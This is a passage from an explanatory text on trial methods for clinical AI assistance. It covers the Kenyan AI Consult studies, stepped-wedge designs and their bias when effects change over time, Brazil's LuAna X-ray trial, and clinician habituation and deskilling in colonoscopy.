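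To test whether AI marks on chest X-rays improve the detection of lung cancer, a trial would hide the marks on randomly chosen days and compare the share of cancers reported as abnormal with and without them. X-rays detect about 80% of lung cancers. To show that the AI raised this to 85%, a trial would need about 900 cancers per group, which is about 150,000 X-rays per group at 6 cancers per 1,000 X-rays.

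### One tool in Kenyan clinics, studied twice

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and often work without a doctor. As they type notes into the medical record, a language model checks the entries and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician decides whether to change anything.

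In the first study, Korom and colleagues gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics and compared 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians judged the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the AI. After an introductory month, clinicians with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors. The team's figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the AI and 35% without it.

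The reference standard was weak. The panel judged the written notes, and the AI prompted clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI and 490 without, so some diagnoses may have looked better only because the notes explained them better, which would inflate the measured effect. The panel's physicians also agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict on whether a diagnosis was wrong (kappa 0.23), and such random disagreement tends to shrink the measured effect. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study, and some of its employees were co-authors.

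Agweyu and colleagues then tested whether the tool changed what happened to patients after the visit. They randomized 103 clinicians at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Staff who did not know which group patients were in called them on days 3 and 14, and family physicians judged each reported event.

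| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | Errors that physicians found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| How common without AI | About 35% of visits for diagnostic errors | 2.0% of patients |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors | Failure in 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without |
| Evidence from the other side | 3.8% of patients not feeling better with AI and 4.3% without, possibly chance | Higher ratings for diagnoses, treatment plans and notes |

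In the 2026 study, the raw percentages showed more failures with AI, but after the team adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result probably reversed because the clinics supplied patients to the two groups in different proportions. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585. If failure was more common at the clinics that supplied most of the AI group, the raw comparison would make the AI look worse than it was. Randomizing half of the clinicians within each clinic, as in the 2025 study, reduces this problem.

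The trial's reviewers also rated 2,000 consultations from the medical record. With AI, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. On more specific measures, clinicians with AI were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly for fever or to identify high blood pressure, although some of these comparisons involved few patients. A gain in quality is plausible, but the evidence for it again depends heavily on what clinicians wrote in the record.

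The AI also had less effect than it could have because clinicians often did not fully follow its advice. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, reviewers considered 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%.

The two studies are compatible because diagnostic errors are much more common than treatment failures and often do not cause them. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician decides. Suppose the AI prevents 55 diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits, as the 2025 figures imply, and one error in 50 causes a treatment failure within two weeks. The AI would then prevent about 1 failure per 1,000 patients, reducing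 the rate from 2.0% to 1.89%. Detecting that reduction would take roughly 250,000 patients per group, even without clustering.

Agweyu and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect, a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. They allowed for a design effect of 1.5, which with about 90 patients per clinician corresponds to a ρ of about 0.006. If the AI reduced failures by 23%, from 2.0% to 1.54%, a trial of this size would have only about a 30% chance of detecting it. The trial makes a halving of treatment failure unlikely, but a smaller, worthwhile benefit remains possible. The team decided against a larger trial to measure hospital admissions and deaths, which would have needed more than 100,000 patients.

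Enrolling patients at higher risk would reduce the number a trial needs. To detect a 20% reduction in a failure rate of 2%, researchers need about 17,000 patients per group before adjusting for clustering. If the failure rate is 10%, they need about 3,200. The result would apply to higher-risk patients, and clinics would still have to decide whether to use the tool for everyone else.

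## Stepped-wedge trials: switching sites to AI at random times

MASAI and the Kenyan trials compared patients whose clinicians had the AI with patients whose clinicians went without it for the whole study. A health service that has already decided to introduce an AI everywhere may be unwilling to withhold it from half of its sites for that long. It usually can't introduce the AI at every site on the same day, so a stepped-wedge trial randomizes the order in which sites get it. All sites begin without the AI, one or more switch to it at each step, and none switches back.

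The table shows an invented trial with three sites. Clinicians' unaided accuracy is 70% in the first month and rises by 1 percentage point a month, perhaps because of a training programme. The AI adds 5 points as soon as a site gets it.

| Accuracy (%) | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 70 | 76 (AI) | 77 (AI) | 78 (AI) |
| Site B | 70 | 71 | 77 (AI) | 78 (AI) |
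| Site C | 70 | 71 | 72 | 78 (AI) |

Hussey and Hughes (2007), in *Design and analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, describe a trial well suited to this design. Health commissioners in Washington state had agreed to let patients with chlamydia or gonorrhoea in every county pass on medicine to their sexual partners. An individually randomized trial had already found that this reduced reinfection. The researchers planned to introduce the practice in 24 county health districts, six at a time in random order, and measure its effect on the whole population.

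### Why the month matters

The simplest analysis of the invented trial would compare all the readings made with AI to all those made without it. The six site-months with AI average 77.3% and the six without it average 70.7%, a difference of 6.7 points. This difference overstates the AI's effect because the AI readings come later, when accuracy would have been higher even without AI. If the AI had no effect, the comparison would still show a gain of 1.7 points. If accuracy had been falling by 1 point a month, a real gain of 5 points would appear as 3.3.

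Comparing each site's accuracy before and after the switch is worse. Site A's average rises from 70% to 77%, and the other two sites also appear to gain 7 points.

The solution is to compare sites within the same month. In month 2, site A is at 76% and the other two are at 71%. In month 3, A and B are at 77% and C is at 72%. The difference is 5 points in both months, which is the correct answer. Months 1 and 4 can't be used this way because, within each, all three sites are working the same way.

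*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* calls comparisons between sites with and without the AI in the same month "vertical", and comparisons of a site before and after it switches "horizontal". Only vertical comparisons rely purely on the randomization. Randomizing the order prevents managers from giving the AI to their most enthusiastic clinics first, but accuracy can still change over time for other reasons, so horizontal comparisons have the same problem as the before-and-after studies of CAD.

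### The Hussey and Hughes model

Hussey and Hughes combine both kinds of comparison in one model, which many later analyses use as their starting point. It describes reading *k* at site *i* in month *j* as

Y*ᵢⱼₖ* = μ + α*ᵢ* + β*ⱼ* + θX*ᵢⱼ* + e*ᵢⱼₖ*

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | Average unaided accuracy in a reference month |
| α*ᵢ* | How far site *i* is above or below the average site, with variance τ² across sites |
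| β*ⱼ* | How much accuracy in month *j* differs from the reference month, at every site |
| X*ᵢⱼ* | 1 if site *i* has the AI in month *j*, and 0 if not |
| θ | Effect of the AI |
| e*ᵢⱼₖ* | Chance variation in a single reading, with variance σ*ₑ*² |

In the example, with month 1 as the reference, site A's accuracy in month 3 is 70 + 0 + 2 + 5 = 77. Leaving out β*ⱼ* would add some of the 2-point rise to the estimate of θ. When each reading is either right or wrong, researchers often fit a version that uses the same terms to predict the odds of a correct reading.

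The model also gives the precision of the estimated effect, so a team can calculate the sample size in advance:

Var(θ̂) = Iσ²(σ² + Tτ²) ÷ [(IU − W)σ² + (U² + ITU − TW − IV)τ²]

Here I is the number of sites, T is the number of months, and σ² is σ*ₑ*² divided by the number of readings per site per month. U is the number of site-months with AI. W is the sum over months of the squared number of sites with AI that month. V is the sum over sites of the squared number of months with AI at that site.

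In the example, U is 6, W is 0 + 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, and V is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. The formula becomes

Var(θ̂) = 3σ²(σ² + 4τ²) ÷ (4σ² + 10τ²)

Suppose each site makes 100 readings a month with 70% accuracy. Then σ² is 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100 = 0.0021, and an intracluster correlation of 0.01 makes τ² about the same size. The variance of the estimated effect is 15/14 of σ², or 0.00225, so the standard error is 4.7 percentage points. A trial with 1,200 readings would probably fail to detect the AI's real gain of 5 points. If the team could randomize each reading separately, the standard error would be 2.6 points.

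In this design, differences between sites increase the variance only modestly, because each site acts partly as its own control. The variance would be 0.75σ² if the three sites were identical and 1.2σ² if they were extremely different. A wrong guess about the intracluster correlation therefore matters less than in a trial that gives some sites the AI and others none.

Hussey and Hughes found that, with a fixed number of sites, a trial has the most power when each site switches at its own step, mainly because more steps mean more months of measurement.

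These results depend on the model's assumptions. It treats two readings at the same site as equally alike whether they are a day or a year apart. It assumes that changes over time affect every site equally, which would be false if flu reached one city's hospitals two months before another's. It also assumes that the AI helps every site by the same amount, and that the full benefit appears in the first month and stays constant.

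### When the effect changes after the switch

This last assumption is doubtful for an AI assistant, since clinicians need time to learn how to use it. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2021) shows that when the effect changes over time, the quantity the model estimates need not be an average of the early and late effects, and can lie outside the range of the true effects.

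For the three-site example, with τ² equal to σ², the expected estimate is

1.07 × (effect in the first month of use) + 0.14 × (second month) − 0.21 × (third month)

The weights add up to 1, but the last one is negative. Suppose the AI adds nothing in a site's first month, 2 points in the second and 5 in the third. The average over the three months is 2.3 points, but the expected estimate is −0.8, so an AI that never lowered accuracy at any site would appear slightly harmful.

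The negative weight comes from using sites that already have the AI as a comparison group for sites that have just received it. Between months 3 and 4, site C gets the AI and its accuracy rises from 72% to 73%, which is only the general upward trend. Over the same month, site A enters its third month of use and rises from 74% to 78%. The model assumes that the AI's effect at site A is constant, so it attributes A's 4-point rise to a time trend shared by all sites. Site C would then be expected to rise by 4 points as well. Because it rose by only 1, this comparison gives an estimated AI effect of −3 points.

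The error can also exaggerate the AI's benefit. If the benefit starts at 5 points and fades to 3 and then 1 as the novelty wears off, the expected estimate is 5.6 points, which is higher than the true benefit at any stage. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) derives what the constant-effect model estimates in trials that introduce more than one intervention, where that model can also be biased.

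Kenny and colleagues recommend estimating a separate effect for each month since the switch. This removes the bias but, in the example, raises the standard error of the average effect from 4.7 to 6.6 points. The standard error for the third month of use alone is about 10 points, because only site A reaches a third month.

Teams can recover some precision by continuing to collect data after the last site has switched. They can also make the steps longer, or leave out data from each site's first weeks with the AI. They still have to decide in advance whether the main result is the average effect over a stated period or the effect at the end of it, because the two can differ a lot.

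### LuAna: chest X-rays in nine Brazilian cities

Brazil's LuAna (Lung Analysis) trial uses this design to test AI assistance for general practitioners and other doctors who are not radiologists. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan. The Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein in São Paulo developed the software with the health ministry. It looks for signs of tuberculosis and for abnormalities such as collapsed lungs, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart.

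The clusters are nine cities in three batches, and the trial runs for ten monthly periods. Within each batch, the team draws lots to decide when each city switches. Before the switch, doctors interpret X-rays alone. After it, they record their own answer first, then see the software's scores and a heatmap, and can revise. Two chest radiologists set the reference standard without seeing the doctor's answer or the AI's, and a more senior one settles disagreements. The team has promised not to change the model or its thresholds during the trial.

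Data collection began in January 2026 and was due to end in September. The team expected to publish results by January 2027 but had not done so by early December, so only the plan can be judged so far.

One strength of LuAna is that it records two answers in the AI months. Unlike the sequential studies of CAD, it also has unaided months, in which doctors expect no second look. After the switch, doctors' first answers may get worse because they rely on the software or better because they learn from it, and the trial can measure only the net effect.

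#### More than one primary outcome

The protocol describes its main outcome in several ways. The stated objective is to measure the difference in accuracy per examination between doctors with the AI and usual practice. The sample-size calculation also uses whether the doctor labelled an X-ray correctly. But the outcomes section defines the outcome as whether the doctor correctly identified any of five abnormalities, and the caption to a workflow diagram describes a comparison of detection rates before and after the doctor sees the AI's output.

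Detection rate and overall accuracy can change in opposite directions. Suppose 40 of 100 X-rays are abnormal. Doctors alone spot 27 of the 40 and clear 54 of the 60 normal ones. With the AI, they spot 31 but clear only 48. The detection rate has risen by 10 percentage points, as the researchers hoped, but overall accuracy has fallen from 81% to 79%.

Such a result is quite possible with this software. In the team's internal tests, it wrongly flagged about half of the X-rays that showed no cloudy areas in the lung. On an outside set, it wrongly flagged 28% of such X-rays.

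The before-and-after version uses only the AI months, so it doesn't use the randomized switching times and has the same weaknesses as the sequential studies of CAD. The team should have chosen one primary outcome and treated the others as secondary.

#### How many X-rays?

da Silva and colleagues give an "average cluster size" of 37, without defining it. If that means 37 X-rays per city over the whole trial, the total is 333. Even a simple trial that randomized individual X-rays would need about 625 to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 67% to 77%, so 333 would be far too few.

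ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Diagnostic Support Algorithms in Chest X-rays* lists a planned enrolment of 1,470, which supports reading 37 as the number per city per month. If each of the nine cities takes part for four months, the total is 37 × 9 × 4 = 1,332. Adding the 10% that the protocol allows for unusable images gives 1,465, five short of the registered figure. A batch of three cities also needs four months if one city switches each month, as in the invented trial. Three such batches fit into ten months if each starts in the last month of the one before.

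So 37 almost certainly means 37 X-rays per city per month. If we treat each batch as a separate three-site trial, the Hussey and Hughes formula then gives a power of about 74%, reasonably close to the planned 80%. Comparisons between batches in the months they share could add a little power. With only 333 X-rays in all, the power would be about 27%.

Reports of stepped-wedge trials should explain how the sample size was determined, but many omit details. *Systematic review finds major deficiencies in sample size methodology and reporting* examined 60 stepped-wedge trials published up to 2014. Twenty-one did not report the cluster size, and none reported all nine items the review looked for.

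The calculation also assumes an intracluster correlation of 0.001 to 0.003, which means that unaided accuracy typically differs between cities by only about 2 percentage points. That seems optimistic for centres that range from primary care clinics to specialist tuberculosis units. Even if the correlation were 0.05, though, power would fall only from about 74% to about 61%.

#### The planned analysis

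The team's model improves on the basic one. It includes the calendar month and the time since each city switched, so it allows for both a general trend and an AI effect that changes after the switch. But if the model treats the effect as changing in a straight line with time since the switch, the coefficient for the AI is the effect at the moment of switching, not the average effect. The team needs to say which of these will be its main result.

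The trial also covers all five regions of Brazil, and the flu season usually comes earlier in the north than in the south, so a single set of month effects may fit some cities badly. When trends differ between clusters, Hussey and Hughes suggest grouping clusters with similar trends and giving each group its own month effects.

The small number of cities is another concern. Hussey and Hughes simulated a trial with 24 clusters in which the intervention had no effect. The kind of model LuAna will use gave a significant result 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and LuAna's backup method did so 8.4% of the time. Calculating the uncertainty with the jackknife, which leaves out one cluster at a time, brought both close to 5%. With only nine clusters, the LuAna team has more reason to use a correction of this kind.

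Finally, the doctors choose which X-rays to add to the study, and 37 a month is probably a small share of those taken in a city. Doctors who can get advice from the app may use it more for difficult cases. The AI months would then contain harder X-rays than the unaided months, making the AI look less useful than it is. Enrolling every eligible X-ray on randomly chosen days would reduce this risk.

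### A stepped wedge or a parallel trial

In a parallel trial, some sites have the AI throughout and the others never do. LuAna could have used this design, so we can use its numbers to compare it with the stepped wedge. The table gives the standard error of the estimated gain, in percentage points, for 1,332 X-rays from nine cities over four months. In the parallel version, five cities have the AI and four don't.

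| Intracluster correlation | Parallel trial | Stepped wedge in three batches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002, as LuAna assumes | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| 0.05 | 7.1 | 4.5 |

If cities are as similar as the LuAna team assumes, the parallel trial is clearly more precise. The stepped wedge is better when there are few sites and they differ widely, because it partly compares each site with itself. A parallel trial could reduce that advantage by measuring every site for a month before any of them gets the AI.

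The figures for the stepped wedge also assume that the AI's effect stays constant over months of use. A parallel trial does not need that assumption because it has sites with and without the AI in every month, so it can measure the effect in the fourth month of use as directly as in the first. A stepped wedge has no unaided sites left for comparison at the end.

The usual ethical argument for the stepped wedge is that every site gets the intervention. According to da Silva and colleagues, this makes the trial fairer and more acceptable, since withholding something expected to help can be contentious. But *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that if the main purpose is to measure an effect and nobody seriously doubts that the intervention works, researchers have no ethical justification for making some sites wait. The design is defensible when the intervention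 is being introduced for its benefits anyway and has to be introduced gradually. Randomizing the order then does not disadvantage patients, and it gives better evidence than most non-randomized evaluations.

LuAna only partly fits that description. Its team will discuss continued access with the health ministry if the software proves beneficial, so a national rollout had not been settled. It is also uncertain whether the AI helps these doctors, which is a good reason to randomize but a weak reason to give it to every city within months. The protocol describes the study as observational, with the AI's output appearing after the doctor has decided how to manage the patient. If so, patients in the cities that switch last lose little by waiting.

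A parallel trial can address most of the fairness concern by promising to give the comparison sites the AI at the end if it works. It can also start sites in batches as they become ready, which matters because sites may not all be ready together. For example, only 3 of LuAna's 13 centres were ready to enrol patients in November 2025. A stepped-wedge trial is easier to justify where managers have already committed to the AI, can train only a few sites at a time, and would otherwise introduce it in whatever order was convenient, with no randomized comparison.

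## Measuring effects that change as clinicians get used to the AI

The standard stepped-wedge model treats the AI's effect as constant from a clinician's first month with it to the last. But clinicians may change in at least three ways as they use it.

Clinicians may learn to use the AI better, for instance by noticing which kinds of flag are usually false. Lehman's team left out each radiologist's first year with CAD to allow for a learning period.

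They may also slide into over-reliance or, after many false alarms, stop paying attention to the AI, which is known as alert fatigue.

Finally, clinicians may get worse or better at diagnosing without the AI. They may lose a skill they no longer practise (deskilling), or learn from the AI's corrections, as the Kenyan clinicians apparently did, judging by the fall in visits that began with a red alert. Unaided skill matters to patients whenever the AI is unavailable, for example after a cyber-attack. It also matters to researchers, who usually measure the AI's benefit against unaided readings.

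### Four effects

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) define four effects, each comparing outcomes at the same point in time between clinicians with different histories of AI use.

| Effect | Clinicians who | Compared with clinicians who |
|---|---|---|
| Global | have used the AI on every case, including this one | have never used it |
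| Immediate | are using the AI for the first time | have never used it |
| Habituation | have used the AI on every case, including this one | are using it for the first time |
| Skilling | used the AI on every earlier case but do not have it now | have never used it |

The global effect equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, because the first-time users' results cancel when the two are added.

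Suppose that in the fourth month of a trial, clinicians who have never had the AI diagnose 70% of cases correctly. Those using it for the first time get 76% right, and those who have had it from the start get 71% right. The immediate effect is +6 points, the habituation effect is −5, and the global effect is +1. If clinicians who have just lost the AI get 67% right, the skilling effect is −3.

A trial that measured only the global effect would suggest the AI was nearly useless. The other figures show that it can help but that the benefit fades with use, so retraining clinicians or showing them the AI's advice on fewer cases might work better than improving the algorithm. If the AI did harm at first and helped later, clinicians would need practice before using it on real patients. The effects do not show why a benefit faded, since either over-reliance or neglect could cause it. Wang and Baiocchi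 suggest interviewing the clinicians to find out.

Comparing new and existing users of the AI in the same month also separates habituation from other changes. Suppose the AI's benefit to its first users fell from 6 points in month 1 to 1 point in month 4, but clinicians who first got it in month 4 gained 4 points that month. Habituation would then explain 3 of the 5 lost points. The other 2 would have another cause, such as easier patients or clinicians who had become more experienced.

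### Why randomizing each case can mislead

Some trials randomize each case, so the same clinician works with the AI on some patients and without it on others. In the first example, suppose each clinician uses the AI on a random half of cases, and each change is half as large as a result. On assisted cases, accuracy falls from 76% to 73.5% as clinicians get used to the AI. On unassisted cases, it falls from 70% to 68.5% as they lose skill. The trial would measure a gain of 5 points, although a hospital that used the AI for every case would gain only 1 point.

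This is a form of the contamination that affects trials in routine care, because each assignment also influences how the clinician handles later patients.

A trial can also understate the AI's benefit. Wang and Baiocchi modelled clinicians who agree with the AI more often as they gain experience with it. Suppose the AI is right in 80% of cases, and agreement rises by 20 points on right and wrong advice alike. In every 100 cases, clinicians then get 16 more right and 4 more wrong, a net gain of 12. Clinicians who have the AI for half their cases would show about half that gain, so the trial would understate the benefit by about 6 points.

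In a second model, clinicians agree with the AI less often after each mistake they notice, and a trial that randomizes cases overstates the benefit. The long-run error is largest when the AI is right 75% of the time, because a more accurate AI causes less fatigue and clinicians lose less by ignoring a less accurate one.

### Giving and withdrawing the AI at staggered times

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" to measure all four effects. Some clinicians always have the AI and some never do. Others gain it at randomly assigned times, as in an ordinary stepped wedge. The rest start with it and lose it at randomly assigned times. The table shows how their formula would divide up 100 clinicians in an invented four-month trial.

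| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always has the AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | 15 |
| Never has the AI | – | – | – | – | 18 |
| Gains it in month 2 | – | AI | AI | AI | 12 |
| Gains it in month 3 | – | – | AI | AI | 13 |
| Gains it in month 4 | – | – | – | AI | 15 |
| Loses it in month 2 | AI | – | – | – | 8 |
| Loses it in month 3 | AI | AI | – | – | 9 |
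| Loses it in month 4 | AI | AI | AI | – | 10 |

In month 4, comparing clinicians who have just gained the AI with those who have never had it measures the immediate effect. Comparing clinicians who have just lost the AI with those who have never had it measures the skilling effect. An ordinary stepped wedge trial cannot measure the skilling effect because nobody loses the AI.

The drawback is that each comparison has a smaller sample. Clinicians who have not yet switched can count toward the global effect, so 80 of the 100 contribute to it in month 2. By month 4 only 33 do, the 15 who have always had the AI and the 18 who never have. In a parallel trial with 50 clinicians in each group, all 100 would contribute. The double wedge would need about three times as many clinicians to estimate the global effect in month 4 as precisely, and a longer trial would have even fewer clinicians in each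 comparison.

In small trials, randomizing cases can estimate the global effect better than the double wedge does, despite its bias, because the estimate varies less by chance. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing agreement, the double wedge was more accurate overall only with at least about 175 clinicians when exposure raised agreement by 20 points, and about 3,700 when it raised agreement by 5 points. However, a trial that randomizes cases cannot estimate the other three effects without further assumptions.

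A team that needs the four effects only at the end could run an ordinary parallel trial and switch a random half of each group to the other arm for the last month. With 100 clinicians, this would leave 25 in each of the four resulting groups, and all 100 would contribute to the estimate of the global effect until the switch.

Both versions require that the software follow each clinician's schedule and that clinicians not influence one another's use of the AI. Wang and Baiocchi's calculations treat each period as a single decision, so if a period lasts a month, the effect of "first use" is an average over that month, when clinicians may already be changing. The framework covers only an AI that gives one recommendation and stays the same, which leaves out most uses of language models.

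Few trials test for these changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, 149 of them in medicine, published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 51 trials (19%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or persisted after people lost access to the algorithm, although every trial had participants who used the algorithm more than once. The median participant made 28 decisions, which is probably too few to reveal changes that take months. An AI tool did the search and screening, so the review may have missed some trials. Wang checked the extracted data by hand and corrected the entry on repeated use for 36 trials.

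### Changing agreement in the pulmonary embolism rollout

The pulmonary embolism study by Goldsmith-Pinkham covers a much longer period. It includes 117,063 scans from eight sites, which introduced the AI at different times between 2019 and 2022. Clinicians rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year, after which the rate roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in 2–3% of cases throughout.

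The drop in the rejection rate could mean that radiologists learned when to trust the AI or that they stopped checking it. The rejection rate cannot distinguish the two. Suppose that the AI flags 100 scans each year, 85 with a clot and 15 without.

| | False flags rejected, of 15 | Real clots rejected, of 85 | Total rejected | Flags judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 15 | 15 | 30 | 85 |
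| Second year, if radiologists learned | 12 | 0 | 12 | 97 |
| Second year, if they stopped checking | 2 | 10 | 12 | 77 |

Agreement with the AI rises by the same amount in both versions of the second year, but accuracy rises in one and falls in the other. Researchers need a reference standard to tell them apart, but this study compared the radiologists' reports only with the AI's output. An independent expert panel could provide that standard by rereading a random sample of flagged scans from each year.

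Follow-up scans are only weak evidence of whether radiologists were right to reject the AI's flags. When a radiologist had rejected the AI's flag and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on the later scan in 31% of cases and both found none in 65%. But few patients had a second scan, those who did probably had doctors who were still worried, and a clot can form or dissolve between scans.

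Even the change in agreement may be only partly due to habituation, because the manufacturer improved the software's interface during the study, and some radiologists left while others joined. Among the radiologists who rejected the most flags (those at the 95th percentile), the rejection rate fell and then rose again, from about 65% at the start to 30% in the second year and 50% by the fifth.

### Unaided colonoscopy after exposure to AI

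The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. For a randomized trial, they kept the software on for some days and off for others.

The team compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The main outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

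| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high as before.

In the last two rows, the AI appears to have raised detection by 2.9 points, but detection with the AI was still 3.1 points lower than before it was introduced. Either difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if the fall in unaided detection is real, some randomized trials of AI in colonoscopy may have exaggerated its benefit, because they compared it with unaided endoscopists whose detection the AI had already worsened. This is the same problem that arises from randomizing each case,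 but over days.

Measuring the skilling effect requires a comparison with endoscopists who went without the AI during the same months, and the study has none. Anything else that changed over the winter could therefore explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that a busier schedule could have left doctors tired or short of time.

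Patients in the later period were also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas are much more common in older people. The adjustment for age only distinguished patients under 60 from the rest, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of all patients.

Detection also fell unevenly, from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, whose drop could be due to chance. It fell most at the centres with the highest initial rates, as would be expected if some of them had had an unusually good few months before the AI arrived. The number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) found per colonoscopy did not change.

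Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, and thought they might instead have changed their habits on days without the AI. That would be no better for patients examined on those days, but a habit may be easier to reverse than a lost skill. In a letter responding to the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors had shifted their attention to other parts of the examination. They argued that this shift is safe if hospitals schedule practice without the AI and track aided and unaided performance separately. In a reply printed alongside the letter, Budzyń's team called its own study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

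### Later studies of unaided skill

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
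|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100–1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced group improved with the AI, and neither group's unaided detection changed significantly after the AI was withdrawn. Detection appeared to rise from 31.9% to 36.3% mostly because three endoscopists with below-average rates did few examinations in the last phase. When each endoscopist was compared with themselves, the odds ratio was 1.03.

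This is weak evidence against deskilling. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced endoscopists did their last-phase colonoscopies on average about 17 months after their first-phase ones, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish endoscopists were still using the AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once endoscopists stop using the AI.

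*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 endoscopists who worked both with and without AI. Those who started with high detection rates kept improving in their unaided examinations, and the others did not change significantly. People can improve for many reasons over three years, so this too shows only that any loss of unaided skill was smaller than the gains from other sources.

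Trainees may respond differently, because they have less skill to lose and more to learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so the difference may reflect the individuals more than their training.

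## Working out whether an assistant's influence was good or bad

Suppose an AI raises doctors' accuracy from 70% to 71.5%. The doctors may have used it to fix a few mistakes without making new ones, or to fix many while making almost as many new ones. The average gain is the same, but in the second case some patients got a wrong diagnosis that the same doctor, working alone, would have got right.

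### Corrected and introduced errors

To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know whether the doctor alone was right, whether the AI was right, and what the doctor decided after seeing the AI's advice. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 decisions. It is laid out like the earlier table of 100 ill patients but also includes healthy patients.

| Who would be right | Decisions | Doctor alone is right | Doctor using AI is right | Change |
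|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both doctor and AI | 610 | 610 | 610 | 0 |
| Only the AI | 190 | 0 | 60 | 60 errors corrected |
| Only the doctor | 90 | 90 | 45 | 45 errors introduced |
| Neither | 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 715 | +15 |

The net gain is 15 decisions, or 1.5 percentage points. The doctors followed the AI in 60 of the 190 cases where doing so helped (32%) and in 45 of the 90 where it did harm (50%), so they were more likely to follow bad advice than good. They still gained overall because the AI was right in about two-thirds of their disagreements with it.

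The number of changed decisions also affects how precisely the gain can be estimated. If the 1,000 decisions are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 1.5-point gain runs from about −0.5 to +3.5 points, so the gain could be due to chance. If the doctors had corrected 15 errors and introduced none, the gain would be the same, but the interval would run from about 0.7 to 2.3 points.

A count of errors also treats them all as equally bad. If most of the 60 corrected errors were false alarms and most of the 45 introduced errors were missed cancers, patients would probably be worse off with the AI. Researchers should therefore report both numbers separately for patients who were ill and patients who were not.

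### Seeing a decision change

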